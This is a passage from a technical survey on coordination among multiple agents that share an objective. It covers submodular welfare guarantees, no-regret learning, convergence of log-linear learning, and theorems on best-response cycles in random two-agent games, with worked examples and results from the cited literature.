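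These limits apply to agents with fixed lists of actions that each choose once, based on their own contribution. Parallel computation in general doesn't lose as much quality. *A New Framework for Distributed Submodular Maximization* (2015) gives a method in which machines exchange data between rounds. It nearly matches sequential quality in on the order of 1/ε rounds, where ε is the accepted loss, regardless of the problem's size.

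Letting agents communicate more than turn-taking requires adds little to the worst-case guarantee. *The Impact of Message Passing in Agent-Based Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can pass options on to later agents, who may then choose them. With n agents, no rule for choosing which options to pass on can guarantee more than n/(2n − 1) of the optimum, which is 67% for two agents and 53% for ten.

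### When everyone keeps revising

The results for single choices don't cover repeated simultaneous best response, where welfare can stay near the blind guarantee forever. This happens if the ten-agent example has two shared resources, worth 1.2 and 1.1. Every agent first takes the better one. Each then finds it covered by the others and switches to the second, which is still worth more than a private resource. At the next step they all switch back. Welfare alternates between 1.2 and 1.1, without the good half of the original cycle, and averages about 11% of the optimum, which is 10.3.

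The average can't be much worse than this. As in the turn-taking proof, the amounts that the oᵢ would each add to the other agents' last actions sum to at least OPT − W(t − 1). Each agent's new action promises to add at least as much as oᵢ. That amount is at most what the action is worth on its own, which in turn is at most W(t). Therefore

n · W(t) + W(t − 1) ≥ OPT.

If the agents start with nothing, average welfare over any number of steps is at least OPT/(n + 1). The example with two shared resources gets close to this bound, since the ratio approaches 1/n as their values fall towards 1. So repetition alone doesn't improve the guarantee beyond order 1/n, and a team of 100 agents could average about 1% of the best possible welfare.

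Repetition does help if information flows in one direction only. If the ten agents in the original example are numbered and each sees only those with lower numbers, all ten take the shared resource at step 1. At step 2, agent 1 sees nobody and stays, while the other nine see agent 1 there and move to their private resources. The team reaches the optimum of 10.1, and nobody moves again.

In general, as Gharesifard and Smith point out, agent 1's choice is final after step 1, agent 2's after step 2, and so on. By step n, the simultaneous process reaches the same profile as turn-taking in that order, with the same guarantee of one half if every agent sees all its predecessors. The process needs an agreed ranking but no schedule of turns. It also prevents early agents from adapting to later ones, even when that would help.

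### Learning from many steps instead of the last one

Agents who see everyone can keep the guarantee of one half, at least on average, if they react to more than just the previous step. A standard requirement is that they have no regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have added to welfare by repeating its best single action at every step, with the others' actions unchanged, than it added with the actions it chose. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per step tends to zero.

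Best response fails this test in the cycles above. With two shared resources, an agent adds nothing at any step, because the other nine always choose the same resource it does. It would have added 1 each time by choosing its private resource.

Now let R be the largest regret per step of any agent. Each agent's actions did almost as well as oᵢ would have done against the same choices by the others, with a shortfall of at most R per step. As before, the agents' contributions at a step add up to at most W(t), and those of the oᵢ would have added up to at least OPT − W(t). Averaging over the steps gives

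average welfare ≥ OPT/2 − nR/2.

As R falls to zero, average welfare rises to at least half of the optimum. The agents may never converge, and welfare can still be low at individual steps. *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) reports this kind of guarantee for a wider class of submodular games, including games with private payoffs.

*Distributed Online Submodular Maximization under Communication Delays* (Xu and Tzoumas, 2026) gives an algorithm of this type for teams such as cameras tracking moving targets. At each step, all agents draw their actions at once from their current probabilities. Each agent later learns what the others did at that step, calculates how much its own action added to the objective, and raises or lowers that action's probability. The algorithm needs no forecast of the objective, and it can use delayed reports because it matches each one to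 the step it describes.

If information about every agent eventually arrives, long-run average welfare is at least 1/(1 + κ) of the welfare of the best fixed profile, where κ is the curvature. In the worst case, κ = 1 and the guarantee is one half. Ignoring logarithms, the error per step is of order n√((m + d)/T), where m is the largest number of actions, d the longest delay and T the number of steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps.

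When an agent can't see some of the others, the guarantee falls by an amount that depends on how much its actions overlap with theirs. If the ten agents in the original example never hear from one another, each learns that the shared resource is worth most and stays there, so welfare remains at 1.1. This reduction exceeds half the optimum, so the bound guarantees nothing. Relaying messages through intermediate agents avoids the reduction but lengthens the delays, so Xu and Tzoumas find a trade-off between eventual quality and speed of learning. *Performance-Aware Self-Configurable Multi-Agent Networks* (2024) instead lets agents choose which neighbours to listen to within their bandwidth limits.

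Small steps can let agents settle while they all move together, and they also protect welfare. In *Jacobi-Style Iteration for Distributed Submodular Maximization*, Du, Qian and colleagues (2020) have all agents adjust their probabilities slightly in the direction that sampled outcomes favour. They prove that if best responses are unique, the process converges to an equilibrium worth at least half of the optimum, even when messages arrive late.

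If all ten agents in the original example start on their private resources and gradually shift probability to the shared one, they stop when each takes it with a probability of about 1%. Each agent then faces a 9% chance that another agent also takes the shared resource, which is enough to cancel that resource's advantage of 0.1. The agents therefore never crowd onto it, and expected welfare stays at about 10.

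Some learning methods guarantee more than half of the optimal welfare. *Near-Optimal Online Learning for Multi-Agent Submodular Coordination* (2025) proves a ratio of (1 − e^(−c))/c, apart from a learning error, where c is the curvature of the objective. This ratio is 63% when c is 1 and 79% when c is ½.

Real agents may not agree on when a step begins. Sharma, Xu and Tzoumas (2026), in *Asynchronous Distributed Bandit Submodular Maximization under Heterogeneous Communication Delays*, let each agent act by its own clock and learn from partial reports. In their simulations, an agent that hasn't yet heard from a neighbour assumes that the neighbour repeated its last known action, and corrects its estimate when the report arrives. The welfare guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to the number of agents and to how much the reward can change within the timing error. This loss vanishes as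 the clocks synchronize if the reward changes smoothly over time, but some of it may remain if the reward jumps, as when a target enters or leaves a camera's view.

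## Proofs about reaching the best equilibrium and not just any

Best-response dynamics can't leave an equilibrium, even a poor one. Log-linear learning, also called logit dynamics, avoids this by letting agents sometimes choose worse actions, with larger losses of welfare less likely. At each step, one randomly picked agent computes the welfare W that each of its actions would give if the others kept theirs. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βW). At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and when β is large it almost always best-responds.

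Suppose the team in the small covering game is at (B, C), which is worth 1.2, while the best profile, (A, B), is worth 2.1. Agent 1 would lose only 0.1 by moving to A, and at β = 5 it does so on 38% of its turns. If agent 2 moves next, it almost always takes B, which brings the team to (A, B). From (B, C), the team first reaches (A, B) after about seven turns on average.

### Where the team spends its time

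In the long run, the probability of finding the team at profile a is

π(a) = exp(βW(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(βW) over all profiles. Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, credits this result to Lawrence Blume in 1993. Physicists know the same process as Glauber dynamics, as *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) points out.

To derive the formula, take two profiles x and y that differ only in agent i's action. The team moves from x to y if agent i gets the turn, which has probability 1/n, and then chooses its action in y. That choice has probability exp(βW(y))/S, where S is the sum of exp(βW) over agent i's actions. So

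π(x) · P(x → y) = exp(βW(x)) · exp(βW(y)) / (n · S · Z).

The other agents' actions are the same in x and y, so S is too, and swapping x and y leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Under π, the flow from x to y therefore equals the flow back, so a turn leaves π unchanged. Every profile can lead to every other, and an agent can keep its action on any turn, so the team's distribution approaches π from any start. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) notes that each agent's chance of moving next doesn't affect the long-run distribution.

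For the covering game at β = 5, exp(βW) is about 36,316 for the best profile and 403 for the worse equilibrium, and it sums to 1,130 over the other seven profiles. The team therefore spends 96% of its time at the best profile and 1% at the worse equilibrium, and average welfare is 2.06. At β = 1, the team spends only 29% of its time at the best profile, and average welfare is 1.31.

In other potential games, the formula holds with the potential Φ in place of W, so play concentrates on the profile with the highest potential, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

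### A deep gap between two equilibria

Escape was easy in the covering game because the first move cost only 0.1. Now suppose that two agents each choose left or right. The team scores 10 if both choose left, 8 if both choose right, and 0 if they differ. These are the exact long-run figures, with the average number of turns the team needs to get from 8 to 10:

| β | Time at 10 | Time mismatched | Average welfare | Turns to get from 8 to 10 |
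|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 29% | 6.5 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 9% | 8.4 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 1% | 9.4 | 113 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.01% | 9.8 | about 6,000 |
| 2 | 98% | almost 0 | 9.96 | about 18 million |

With a low β, the team quickly escapes the equilibrium worth 8 but keeps making mistakes, while a high β nearly eliminates mistakes, including the one the team needs to escape. The expected wait to escape grows roughly as 2·exp(8β), because the first agent to move gives up 8. The long-run odds of being at the equilibrium worth 10 rather than the one worth 8 grow only as exp(2β), so raising β enough to multiply those odds by ten multiplies the wait by about 10,000.

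The best β therefore depends on how long the team has. Over 1,000 turns starting from 8, a team with β = 0.5 averages more than 9, while a team with β = 2 will almost certainly still be at 8. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) study both the expected welfare in this process's long-run distribution and the time needed to approach that distribution. One compromise is to start with a low β and raise it slowly, but this schedule also takes a long time.

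More agents can make escape slow at every β. Suppose lifting the heavy box takes all n agents, and each could sweep instead. Even agents who choose at random need on the order of 2ⁿ turns before they all lift at once. Raising β lengthens the wait, because an agent does better by sweeping unless all the others are already lifting.

Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, prove the first bound on this time that covers all potential games. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it guarantees expected welfare within ε of the optimum after a number of turns of order

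n² · m⁵ · exp(4β),

ignoring logarithms, where m is the number of actions per agent. The required β is about log(mⁿ/ε) divided by ε or by the gap Δ between the best and second-best welfare, whichever is larger. Once ε is below Δ, the time is polynomial in 1/ε, an improvement on earlier bounds that were exponential in 1/ε. But it is exponential in the number of agents. When few profiles are near-optimal, exp(4β) exceeds the fourth power of the number of profiles, so a planner could check every profile far sooner than the bound expires.

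Maddux and colleagues call exponential dependence on n unavoidable because finding a near-optimal profile is NP-complete. A simpler argument gives the same conclusion for agents who learn about W only by evaluating it. If one profile is worth 1 and all the others 0, the agents must evaluate about half the profiles on average to find the best one.

### Unequal precision and restricted moves

The formula requires every agent to have the same β. Suppose the score is 10 if both agents choose left, 8 if both choose right, 7 if only agent 1 chooses right, and 0 if only agent 2 does. With a common β, the team leaves the equilibrium worth 8 more easily than the one worth 10, because agent 2 can switch to left and lower the score by only 1. The smallest drop that leaves the equilibrium worth 10 is 3, when agent 1 switches to right.

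If agent 2's β is instead four times agent 1's, agent 2 switches away from 8 with probability of order exp(−4β), where β is agent 1's value. Agent 1 still switches away from 10 with probability of order exp(−3β), so for large β the team spends nearly all its time at 8. Making agent 2 more careful has lowered the team's welfare, though neither agent's best responses have changed.

Multiplying agent 2's payoff by four would have the same effect. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) show in *The logit-response dynamics* that log-linear learning can fail to select the state with the highest potential when agents' gains don't exactly equal changes in the potential. A designer who combines different language models, or runs copies at different sampling temperatures, should probably not assume that the agents' mistakes will favour the best equilibrium.

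Limits on movement can also change which profile the team favours. Shamma gives an example with these shared payoffs:

| | Agent 2: left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: up | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Agent 1: down | 10 | −10 | −10 |

If agent 2 can go between left and right only through the middle, the team ends up favouring the equilibrium worth 9 over the one worth 10. To leave the equilibrium worth 9, agent 2 must first move to the middle, which loses 9. It must then choose left even though right would restore the 9, so it loses another 9, for a total of 18. Leaving the equilibrium worth 10 loses only 10, because after agent 1 moves up, agent 2 can cross to the right without further loss.

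In binary log-linear learning, the agent compares its current action with one randomly drawn alternative. If agent 2 draws left while at the middle, it moves there half of the time, since both are worth 0. Leaving the profile worth 9 now requires giving up a total of 9 instead of 18, and the profile worth 10 is favoured again. Maddux and colleagues prove a similar time bound for this variant, which needs only two evaluations of W per turn. They also show that their guarantee still holds when the measured payoffs contain small errors.

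### When all agents revise at once

In Max-Cut with three agents, where every pair is linked with a weight of 1, the highest possible welfare is 2, with two agents on one side and one on the other. If the agents take turns revising at β = 5, welfare is at this maximum more than 99.99% of the time. If all three revise at every step with the same β, they are all on the same side more than 99.9% of the time, which gives a welfare of 0.

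When all three agents are on the left, each expects to raise W from 0 to 2 by switching, so they nearly always switch together. A two-one split doesn't last either, because the two agents on the same side are each indifferent, and a quarter of the time both switch and join the third. Raising β makes this worse, since the group breaks up only when an agent makes a mistake, and a higher β makes mistakes rarer.

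With two agents, the histories split into two separate turn-taking runs, as they do without noise, so in the long run the agents' actions are independent. Each agent chooses each action as often as it would under turn-taking. If there is a single best profile, it still dominates as β grows. But the two taxis, which have two equally good equilibria, make the same trip half of the time at every β.

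For larger teams, *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) proves that forward and backward flows between profiles balance only in local-interaction games, where the potential is a sum of terms that each involve two agents. In these games, the long-run distribution has a closed form, which differs from the one for turn-taking. The method used to derive the formula above doesn't work in other potential games.

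Letting each agent revise independently with a small probability δ nearly restores the turn-taking distribution. Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, prove that the difference between the two distributions goes to zero as δ does, because when any agent revises, it is then nearly always the only one revising at that step. In the three-agent game with a very high β, the share of time at welfare 0 falls from almost 100% at δ = 1 to 7.7% at δ = ½ and 0.9% at δ = 1/10.

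But a fixed small δ may not be enough as β rises. Two agents moving together can have an easier way out of the best equilibrium, and once single mistakes are rarer than joint moves, the team will mostly leave that way. Donmez and colleagues' bound is useful only if joint moves are rare compared with the least likely sequences of single moves. These sequences become exponentially rarer as β grows, so δ must also shrink exponentially to keep the guarantee, which slows the team further. *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) proves that suitable variants still select only the highest potential as noise vanishes, even with simultaneous updates. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig and Pavel, 2018) extends this approach to agents who revise independently and also have restricted moves.

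*Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Penna, 2012) studies games in which best response without mistakes always reaches the equilibrium, whatever the order of moves. It constructs one such game, where each agent has its own payoffs, in which a bad schedule amplifies mistakes so much that the agents will probably never reach the equilibrium, even when the probability of a mistake is exponentially small in the number of agents. If mistakes are rare enough for the particular game and schedule, convergence takes almost no longer than without them.

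### Agents whose noise stays fixed

Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, treat β as a limit on the agents' abilities and ask how the network can compensate for it. Each agent decides whether to attempt a joint task with its neighbours. An agent that attempts the task earns 1 for each neighbour who also attempts it, minus a difficulty θ for every neighbour it has. An agent that doesn't attempt it earns nothing. If θ is below ½, the potential is highest when everyone attempts the task.

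The long-run probability of that profile rises with β and with every added link. For N agents with K neighbours each, it is at least

(1 / (1 + exp(−βK(½ − θ))))^N.

With 14 agents and θ = 0.3, this guarantees a 90% probability at β = 12.2 if each agent has two neighbours, and at β = 1.9 if all agents are linked to each other. Wang and colleagues find that spreading a fixed number of links evenly is best in large networks.

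Part of this benefit arises because an agent's payoff is summed over its links. An agent with more neighbours therefore has more at stake, which has the same effect as a higher β. If payoffs were averaged over neighbours instead, K would disappear from the bound.

The theorem also does not cover how long the agents take to reach the best equilibrium. On a ring where nobody is attempting the task, the first attempt lowers the potential by 0.6, and each further attempt next to it raises the potential by 0.4. If everyone is linked, the first four attempts lower the potential by 9.6 in total. Multiplying these drops by the β values above gives about 7 for the ring and 18 for the fully linked network, and the wait grows exponentially in that product. The fully linked network therefore coordinates more reliably in the long run but probably takes much longer to get there.

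If θ is between ½ and 1, the agents favour the profile in which nobody attempts the task, even though they would all earn more if everyone attempted it, because each agent responds to its own payoff. If they shared the sum of all payoffs as their objective, then for every θ below 1 the best profile would be the one in which everyone attempts the task.

### Taking joint steps instead of adding noise

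Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, reach the best equilibrium without random mistakes, for objectives that are concave and actions that are continuous. Their counterexample to plain best response has two agents who each choose a number between −100 and 100, with

W = 5 − |x₁ + x₂| − 0.1(x₁² + x₂²).

The best profile is (0, 0), worth 5. If agent 1 starts at 4, agent 2 answers with −4, and the team stops there with a welfare of 1.8. An agent that moved slightly towards zero alone would gain 0.8 per unit in the last term but lose 1 per unit in the middle one. If both moved towards zero by the same amount, the middle term would stay at zero and welfare would rise.

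At each step, minorization-maximization replaces W with a function that equals W at the current profile and lies below it everywhere else, then maximises that function over all the agents' actions. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues construct the function by subtracting from W a multiple of the squared distance from the current profile, and they prove that convergence is exponentially fast when W is strongly concave, as it is here. With a multiple of 0.1, the team halves its distance from the optimum at each step, moving from (4, −4) to (2, −2) and then (1, −1), while welfare rises from 1.8 to 4.2 and then 4.8.

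The method works here because both agents move in the same step. Each step is a joint optimisation much like maximising W itself, so anyone who can do it could probably solve the original problem directly. The paper also tries a distributed version on robots that need to meet, in which agents take turns maximising the replacement function over their own actions. In the two-number game, that version would stay at (4, −4), because subtracting a penalty for moving gives neither agent a reason to move alone.

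The counterexample also depends on the kink in |x₁ + x₂|. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that if the shared part of the objective is differentiable and strongly concave, agents who take turns best-responding converge to the best profile, which is then the only equilibrium.

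## Random games with two agents: theorems about the typical case

Typical behavior in a random game can be very different from the worst case. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* recalls a result by Hart and Mas-Colell that, for any simple rule by which agents respond to the last profile, there is a game that has an equilibrium but in which the rule isn't guaranteed to lead to one. The paper shows that such failures are very rare with many agents, at least for a suitable rule. Those games allow each agent its own payoffs, while this section covers two agents with a shared objective.

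In the random model, each agent has m actions, and the welfare W of each of the m² profiles is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, so best responses are unique. Best responses depend only on the order of the welfare values, so the choice of distribution affects welfare but not paths, cycles or the number of equilibria.

Most of the theorems describe the limit of large m. This limit is plausible for AI agents, which may choose among a huge number of texts or plans. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* gives the example of AI models that debate one another in natural language.

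### Counting the equilibria

Write W as a table in which agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column. A profile is an equilibrium if its value is the largest in its row and its column, which together have 2m − 1 cells. Each of these cells is equally likely to hold the largest value, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/(2m − 1). There are m² profiles, so the expected number of equilibria is

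m² / (2m − 1).

The average number of equilibria is about 25 for m = 50, and close to m/2 whenever m is large. The number varies little from game to game. A central limit theorem that Karelas and colleagues cite gives a standard deviation of about √(m/8). For m = 50 this is 2.5, so most games of this size have between 20 and 30 equilibria.

If the agents' payoffs were unrelated, a profile would be an equilibrium with probability 1/m², because each agent's action would independently have a 1/m chance of being the best of its m actions against the other's. There are m² profiles, so the expected number of equilibria would be only one.

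If one agent has 10 actions and the other has 1,000, the same argument gives an average of 10,000/1,009, or about 9.9, equilibria. No two equilibria can share a row or column, so nearly all of the first agent's 10 actions are part of an equilibrium.

### Why taking turns is quick

Suppose each agent has 50 actions and agent 1 goes first. It picks the largest of the 50 values in its current column. Agent 2 then compares this value with the 49 others in the same row, which neither agent has looked at yet. All 99 values are equally likely to be the largest, so the probability that agent 2 has nothing better is 50/99, just over one half.

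If agent 2 does move, the team is at the largest of 99 values. Agent 1 then has 49 new values to compare with it, so the chance that the run has ended is 99/148, about two thirds. The value to beat keeps getting higher, while the number of new alternatives hardly changes:

| After turn | Values seen so far | New values for the next agent | Chance that the run has ended, if it hadn't before |
|---|---|---|---|
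| 1 | 50 | 49 | 51% |
| 2 | 99 | 49 | 67% |
| 3 | 148 | 48 | 76% |
| 4 | 196 | 48 | 80% |

*Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* derives the exact chances for every step. As m grows, they approach 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The probability that a run needs more than k moves is then

1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1)!

A run takes e − 1 moves on average, or about 1.72, and fewer than 1% of runs need more than four. Adding more actions doesn't lengthen the typical run, because the payoff an agent has to beat rises along with the number of alternatives.

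Even the longest run in a game is short. Once we know who goes first, the starting action of the other agent determines the run, so a game has 2m possible runs. Karelas and colleagues find that the expected number of best-response paths with k steps is about 2m/k!. For m = 50, this gives 0.8 paths with five steps and 0.14 with six. A game with 50 actions per agent therefore seldom has any run of six moves, although the only limit that holds for every such game is 99 moves. (The exponentially long runs in the worst-case proofs need many agents.)

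Karelas and colleagues also prove that the length of the longest path grows like log m / log log m. This formula is accurate only for enormous games. For a million actions per agent, it gives about 5 moves, while an estimate based on the expected number of paths gives 9 or 10, which is still very short for a payoff table with a trillion entries.

### When the agents share only some payoffs

These short runs depend on the shared objective. With unrelated payoffs, agent 2's payoff is independent of the value that agent 1 has just maximised, so agent 2's best response is equally likely to be any of its m actions. The run ends in an equilibrium only if agent 2 picks the action it is already playing, which has probability 1/m. Meanwhile, an agent has more and more older actions it could return to, and returning to one starts a loop.

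Best-response dynamics usually enter a loop before they reach an equilibrium. For two agents with unrelated payoffs, adding up the chances at each step gives a probability of reaching an equilibrium of about 23% with 50 actions each and 2.5% with 5,000. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* proves that this probability goes to zero as m, the number of actions per agent, grows. Karelas and colleagues show that the longest loop in such a game typically has a length of order √m.

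Heinrich, Jang and Mungo (2023), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, find that in large games in general, agents almost never reach an equilibrium if they take turns in a fixed rotation, but almost always do if they move in a random order and an equilibrium exists. A random order doesn't help when there are only two agents, because an agent that gets a second turn in a row has no reason to move again.

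What if the agents agree about some profiles and not others? *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* models this by giving both agents the same payoff at each profile with probability p, and independent payoffs otherwise. The expected number of equilibria is

p · m²/(2m − 1) + (1 − p),

which is 3.4 for m = 50 and p = 0.1. The paper proves that for any fixed p above zero, however small, the probability that turn-taking reaches an equilibrium approaches one as m grows. This remains true if p shrinks as m grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than every power of m.

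A rough calculation shows why a little agreement is enough. With probability p, an agent's best response leads to a profile that both agents value equally. Its partner then has about an even chance of finding nothing better. Each move therefore ends the run with probability at least about p/2, so the agents need about 2/p moves or fewer. They become likely to return to an old action by accident only after about √m moves. When p is 0.1, the agents may need 20 moves, so they can rely on finding an equilibrium only if m is well above 400, and the theorem is of little use for smaller games.

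### Who goes first decides where the team ends up

With a fully shared objective, taking turns always ends at an equilibrium, but the typical game has about m/2 equilibria. Which one the team reaches depends only on the starting action of the agent that moves second, because the other agent's first move replaces its own starting action.

Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024), in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, calculate how many starting actions lead to each equilibrium. Rank the equilibria from best to worst, and let x be an equilibrium's rank divided by m, so that x runs from 0 to about ½. For large m, the expected number of starting actions that lead to this equilibrium is

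exp(√(1 − 2x)).

This is about 2.7 for the best equilibria and falls to 1 for the worst. More runs end at better equilibria because a run can enter an equilibrium only from a lower value, but the advantage is small. With 50 actions, the team reaches the best profile about 5% of the time. Collevecchio and colleagues show that the average rank of the equilibrium reached is (e − 5/2)m, or about 0.22m. For m = 50, that is the 11th best of about 25, compared with the 13th for an equilibrium picked at random.

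Still, even the worst equilibrium is good compared with an ordinary profile. Collevecchio and colleagues prove that it very probably ranks among the best m log m profiles, or only slightly below. When each agent has m = 50 actions, that is roughly the top 200 of 2,500 profiles.

The same method can also show how often the choice of first mover matters. The starting actions that lead to an equilibrium form a kind of random family tree, which contains actions of both agents. Multiplying the number of agent 1's actions in each tree by the number of agent 2's, then averaging over all equilibria, gives a new estimate that both orders of play lead to the same equilibrium from about 2.5/m of all starting profiles. For m = 50, that is about 5%, so changing who moves first changes where the team ends up from about 95% of starting profiles.

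### Moving at once: the two-cycle theorem

The same 5% applies to agents who move at the same time, because their play consists of two interleaved turn-taking paths and settles only if both paths lead to the same equilibrium. Otherwise the agents end in a two-cycle.

This is less surprising given the number of possible endpoints. Every pair of equilibria gives one two-cycle, so a game with 25 equilibria has 300 two-cycles. Half of each agent's actions belong to some equilibrium, so about a quarter of all profiles lie on a two-cycle, and a team that starts at one of these profiles stays in that cycle.

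Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that the cycle usually starts quickly. For any ε between 0 and 1, if m is large enough, two agents moving at once enter a two-cycle within

log ε / log(3/4)

steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05, this is about 10 steps. The number doesn't depend on m, so in a large game the agents try only a tiny fraction of the profiles before they start to cycle.

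The proof reveals values only when an agent needs to compare them, as in the turn-taking calculation. This gets complicated when an agent reconsiders an action it has rejected, because a value that wasn't the largest when the agent first saw it is less likely than a new one to be the largest later. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues avoid the problem by analysing a simpler comparison process, in which each agent chooses only among the actions it has never played and the action it played two steps ago. An agent can then repeat an action only after a gap of exactly two steps, so the process has to end in a two-cycle.

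To see how soon that happens, take m = 50 again and follow the path that begins with agent 2's starting action, b₀. Agent 1 responds with the best of 49 actions, since the comparison process doesn't let it keep its starting action. Agent 2 can then go back to b₀, which gives the largest of 49 values, or switch to one of 48 actions with new values. It goes back with probability 49/97. If it doesn't, the team has found the largest of 97 values on this path, and the chance of a return at the next step is 97/144, which, like the chance at every other step, is above one half.

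If agent 2 returns to b₀, agent 1 faces the same action as two steps earlier and chooses the same best response, so the two agents repeat these choices from then on.

The other path may still be running. If so, the agent whose turn it is compares at most m − 1 new values with the largest of at least m − 1 earlier draws. With probability at least one half, none of the new values is larger, and the agent returns to its earlier action. Both paths have then stopped, and the process is in a two-cycle.

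Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues multiply the two probabilities of ½ and take the process to have at least a ¼ chance of finishing at each step. The chance that it is still running after T steps is then at most (3/4)ᵀ, and setting this equal to ε gives the formula in the theorem. The multiplication is a shortcut, because the two paths often stop at different steps, but the resulting bound is so conservative that it still holds.

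It remains to show that real best-responding agents behave like those in the comparison process. They behave differently only if a best response is an action that the comparison process excludes:

- An agent may go back to an action from three or more steps ago. At step t there are at most t − 2 such actions, and one of them would have to beat the largest of at least m − 1 draws. The probability is at most (t − 2)/(m − 1) for each agent.
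- An agent may keep the action it has just played. The value of the current profile would then have to beat at least m − t − 1 new values, which has probability of at most 1/(m − t).

Over a fixed number of steps, the sum of these probabilities goes to zero as m grows, so in a large enough game the two processes almost always make the same moves until the cycle begins.

If we take the proof literally, "large enough" means more than 10,000 actions per agent for ε = 0.05. The proof's last step divides the permitted failure probability ε into three parts, so it actually establishes a limit of log(ε/3) / log(3/4) steps, or about 14. The bounds above require that many actions to keep the chance of a difference over 14 steps within ε/3.

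The turn-taking results give much better numbers. Each of the two paths is an ordinary turn-taking run, which has about a 1/120 chance of needing more than four moves. The simultaneous profile takes only one action from each path at a time, so the team is on its cycle one step before the slower path reaches its equilibrium. There is therefore at least a 98% chance that the team has reached its final cycle or equilibrium by step 3. Since only about 2.5/m of starting profiles lead to an equilibrium, 50 actions are enough to make a two-cycle about 95% likely.

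### What the cycle costs

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' theorem gives the speed of convergence but not the welfare at the end. The figures below come from new calculations for two agents with 50 actions each.

Suppose the payoffs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The payoff at an equilibrium is the largest of 99 draws and averages 2.5. Agents who take turns end slightly higher, at about 2.6, because they are more likely to reach the better equilibria. The payoff at the best profile is the largest of 2,500 draws and averages 3.5.

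A profile on a two-cycle has an average value of about 0, like a profile picked at random. Its two actions come from different equilibria, and neither agent chose its action to fit the other's current one. The average is very slightly below 0 because the profile shares a row with one equilibrium and a column with the other, so its value must be lower than that of both equilibria.

Agents who take turns have an expected welfare of 2.25 after one move, 2.50 after two and 2.57 after three, while agents who move simultaneously stay close to 0 at every step. Even if we include the 5% of simultaneous runs that settle, the average is only about 0.1. The simultaneous run converges within a few steps, but the team's welfare then stays at the level of random play.

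The dynamics are the same for every continuous distribution, but the size of the loss is not:

| Distribution of payoffs | On a two-cycle | Equilibrium reached by taking turns | Best profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Standard normal | about 0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 8.4 |

With uniform payoffs, the team gets almost all of the best profile's welfare by taking turns and half of it by cycling. With exponential payoffs, where a few profiles are far better than the rest, it gets about 65% by taking turns and 11% by cycling. For normal and exponential payoffs, the gap between taking turns and cycling widens as m grows, because the largest of 2m − 1 draws keeps rising while the average stays the same.

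Skipping a single turn would end the cycle and remove most of the loss. With normally distributed payoffs, it raises expected welfare from 0 to about 2.6.

Whether a real pair of agents faces anything like a random game depends on how closely their choices interact. If each agent contributes separately, so that W = f(a) + g(b), each agent's best action is the same whatever the other does. Barring ties, there is then one equilibrium, and agents who move simultaneously reach it in one step. The random table is at the opposite extreme because its values are unrelated. Two agents writing separate chapters of a manual are probably closer to the separable case, while two agents choosing a file format that both must use are closer to the random one.

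## Random games with three or more agents: simulations

In simulations by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, three or four agents with a shared objective usually reach an equilibrium when they all move at once in a random game. The same researchers proved that two agents nearly always end in a two-cycle instead.

Each payoff in the simulated games is a draw from a standard normal distribution. At any profile, the payoffs of any two agents have correlation λ, while payoffs at different profiles are independent. At λ = 1 all agents get the same payoff, so the game is a common-interest game, and at λ = 0 their payoffs are unrelated. The simulations cover this whole range in steps of 0.05, with a finer grid above 0.85.

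| Agents | Actions each | Games sampled | Usual outcome at high λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 10,000 | Two-cycle |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | Two-cycle |
| 3 | 50 | 1,000 | Equilibrium |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | Equilibrium |
| 4 | 50 | 1,000 | Equilibrium |

For two agents with 50 actions each, at least 90% of runs end in a two-cycle once λ reaches 0.9. With 500 actions each, λ = 0.75 is enough. This is probably because agents with more actions take longer to return to an old action by chance, so they have more time to find pairs of actions that suit them both.

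With three agents, the share of runs that reach an equilibrium approaches one as λ rises. When λ is at least 0.9, those runs take fewer than 100 steps. The pattern is the same with 100 actions and with four agents. However, a sample of 1,000 games can't rule out rare failures, because even if every game had reached an equilibrium, the 99.5% confidence interval would allow a failure rate of up to 0.6%.

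In a game with three agents and 50 actions each, the expected number of equilibria is 845 when the agents share an objective (λ = 1) but only one when their payoffs are unrelated (λ = 0). Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Wiese and Heinrich that, with unrelated payoffs, the fraction of games in which best-response dynamics reach an equilibrium goes to zero as the number of agents or actions grows.

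### A heuristic for why the third agent matters

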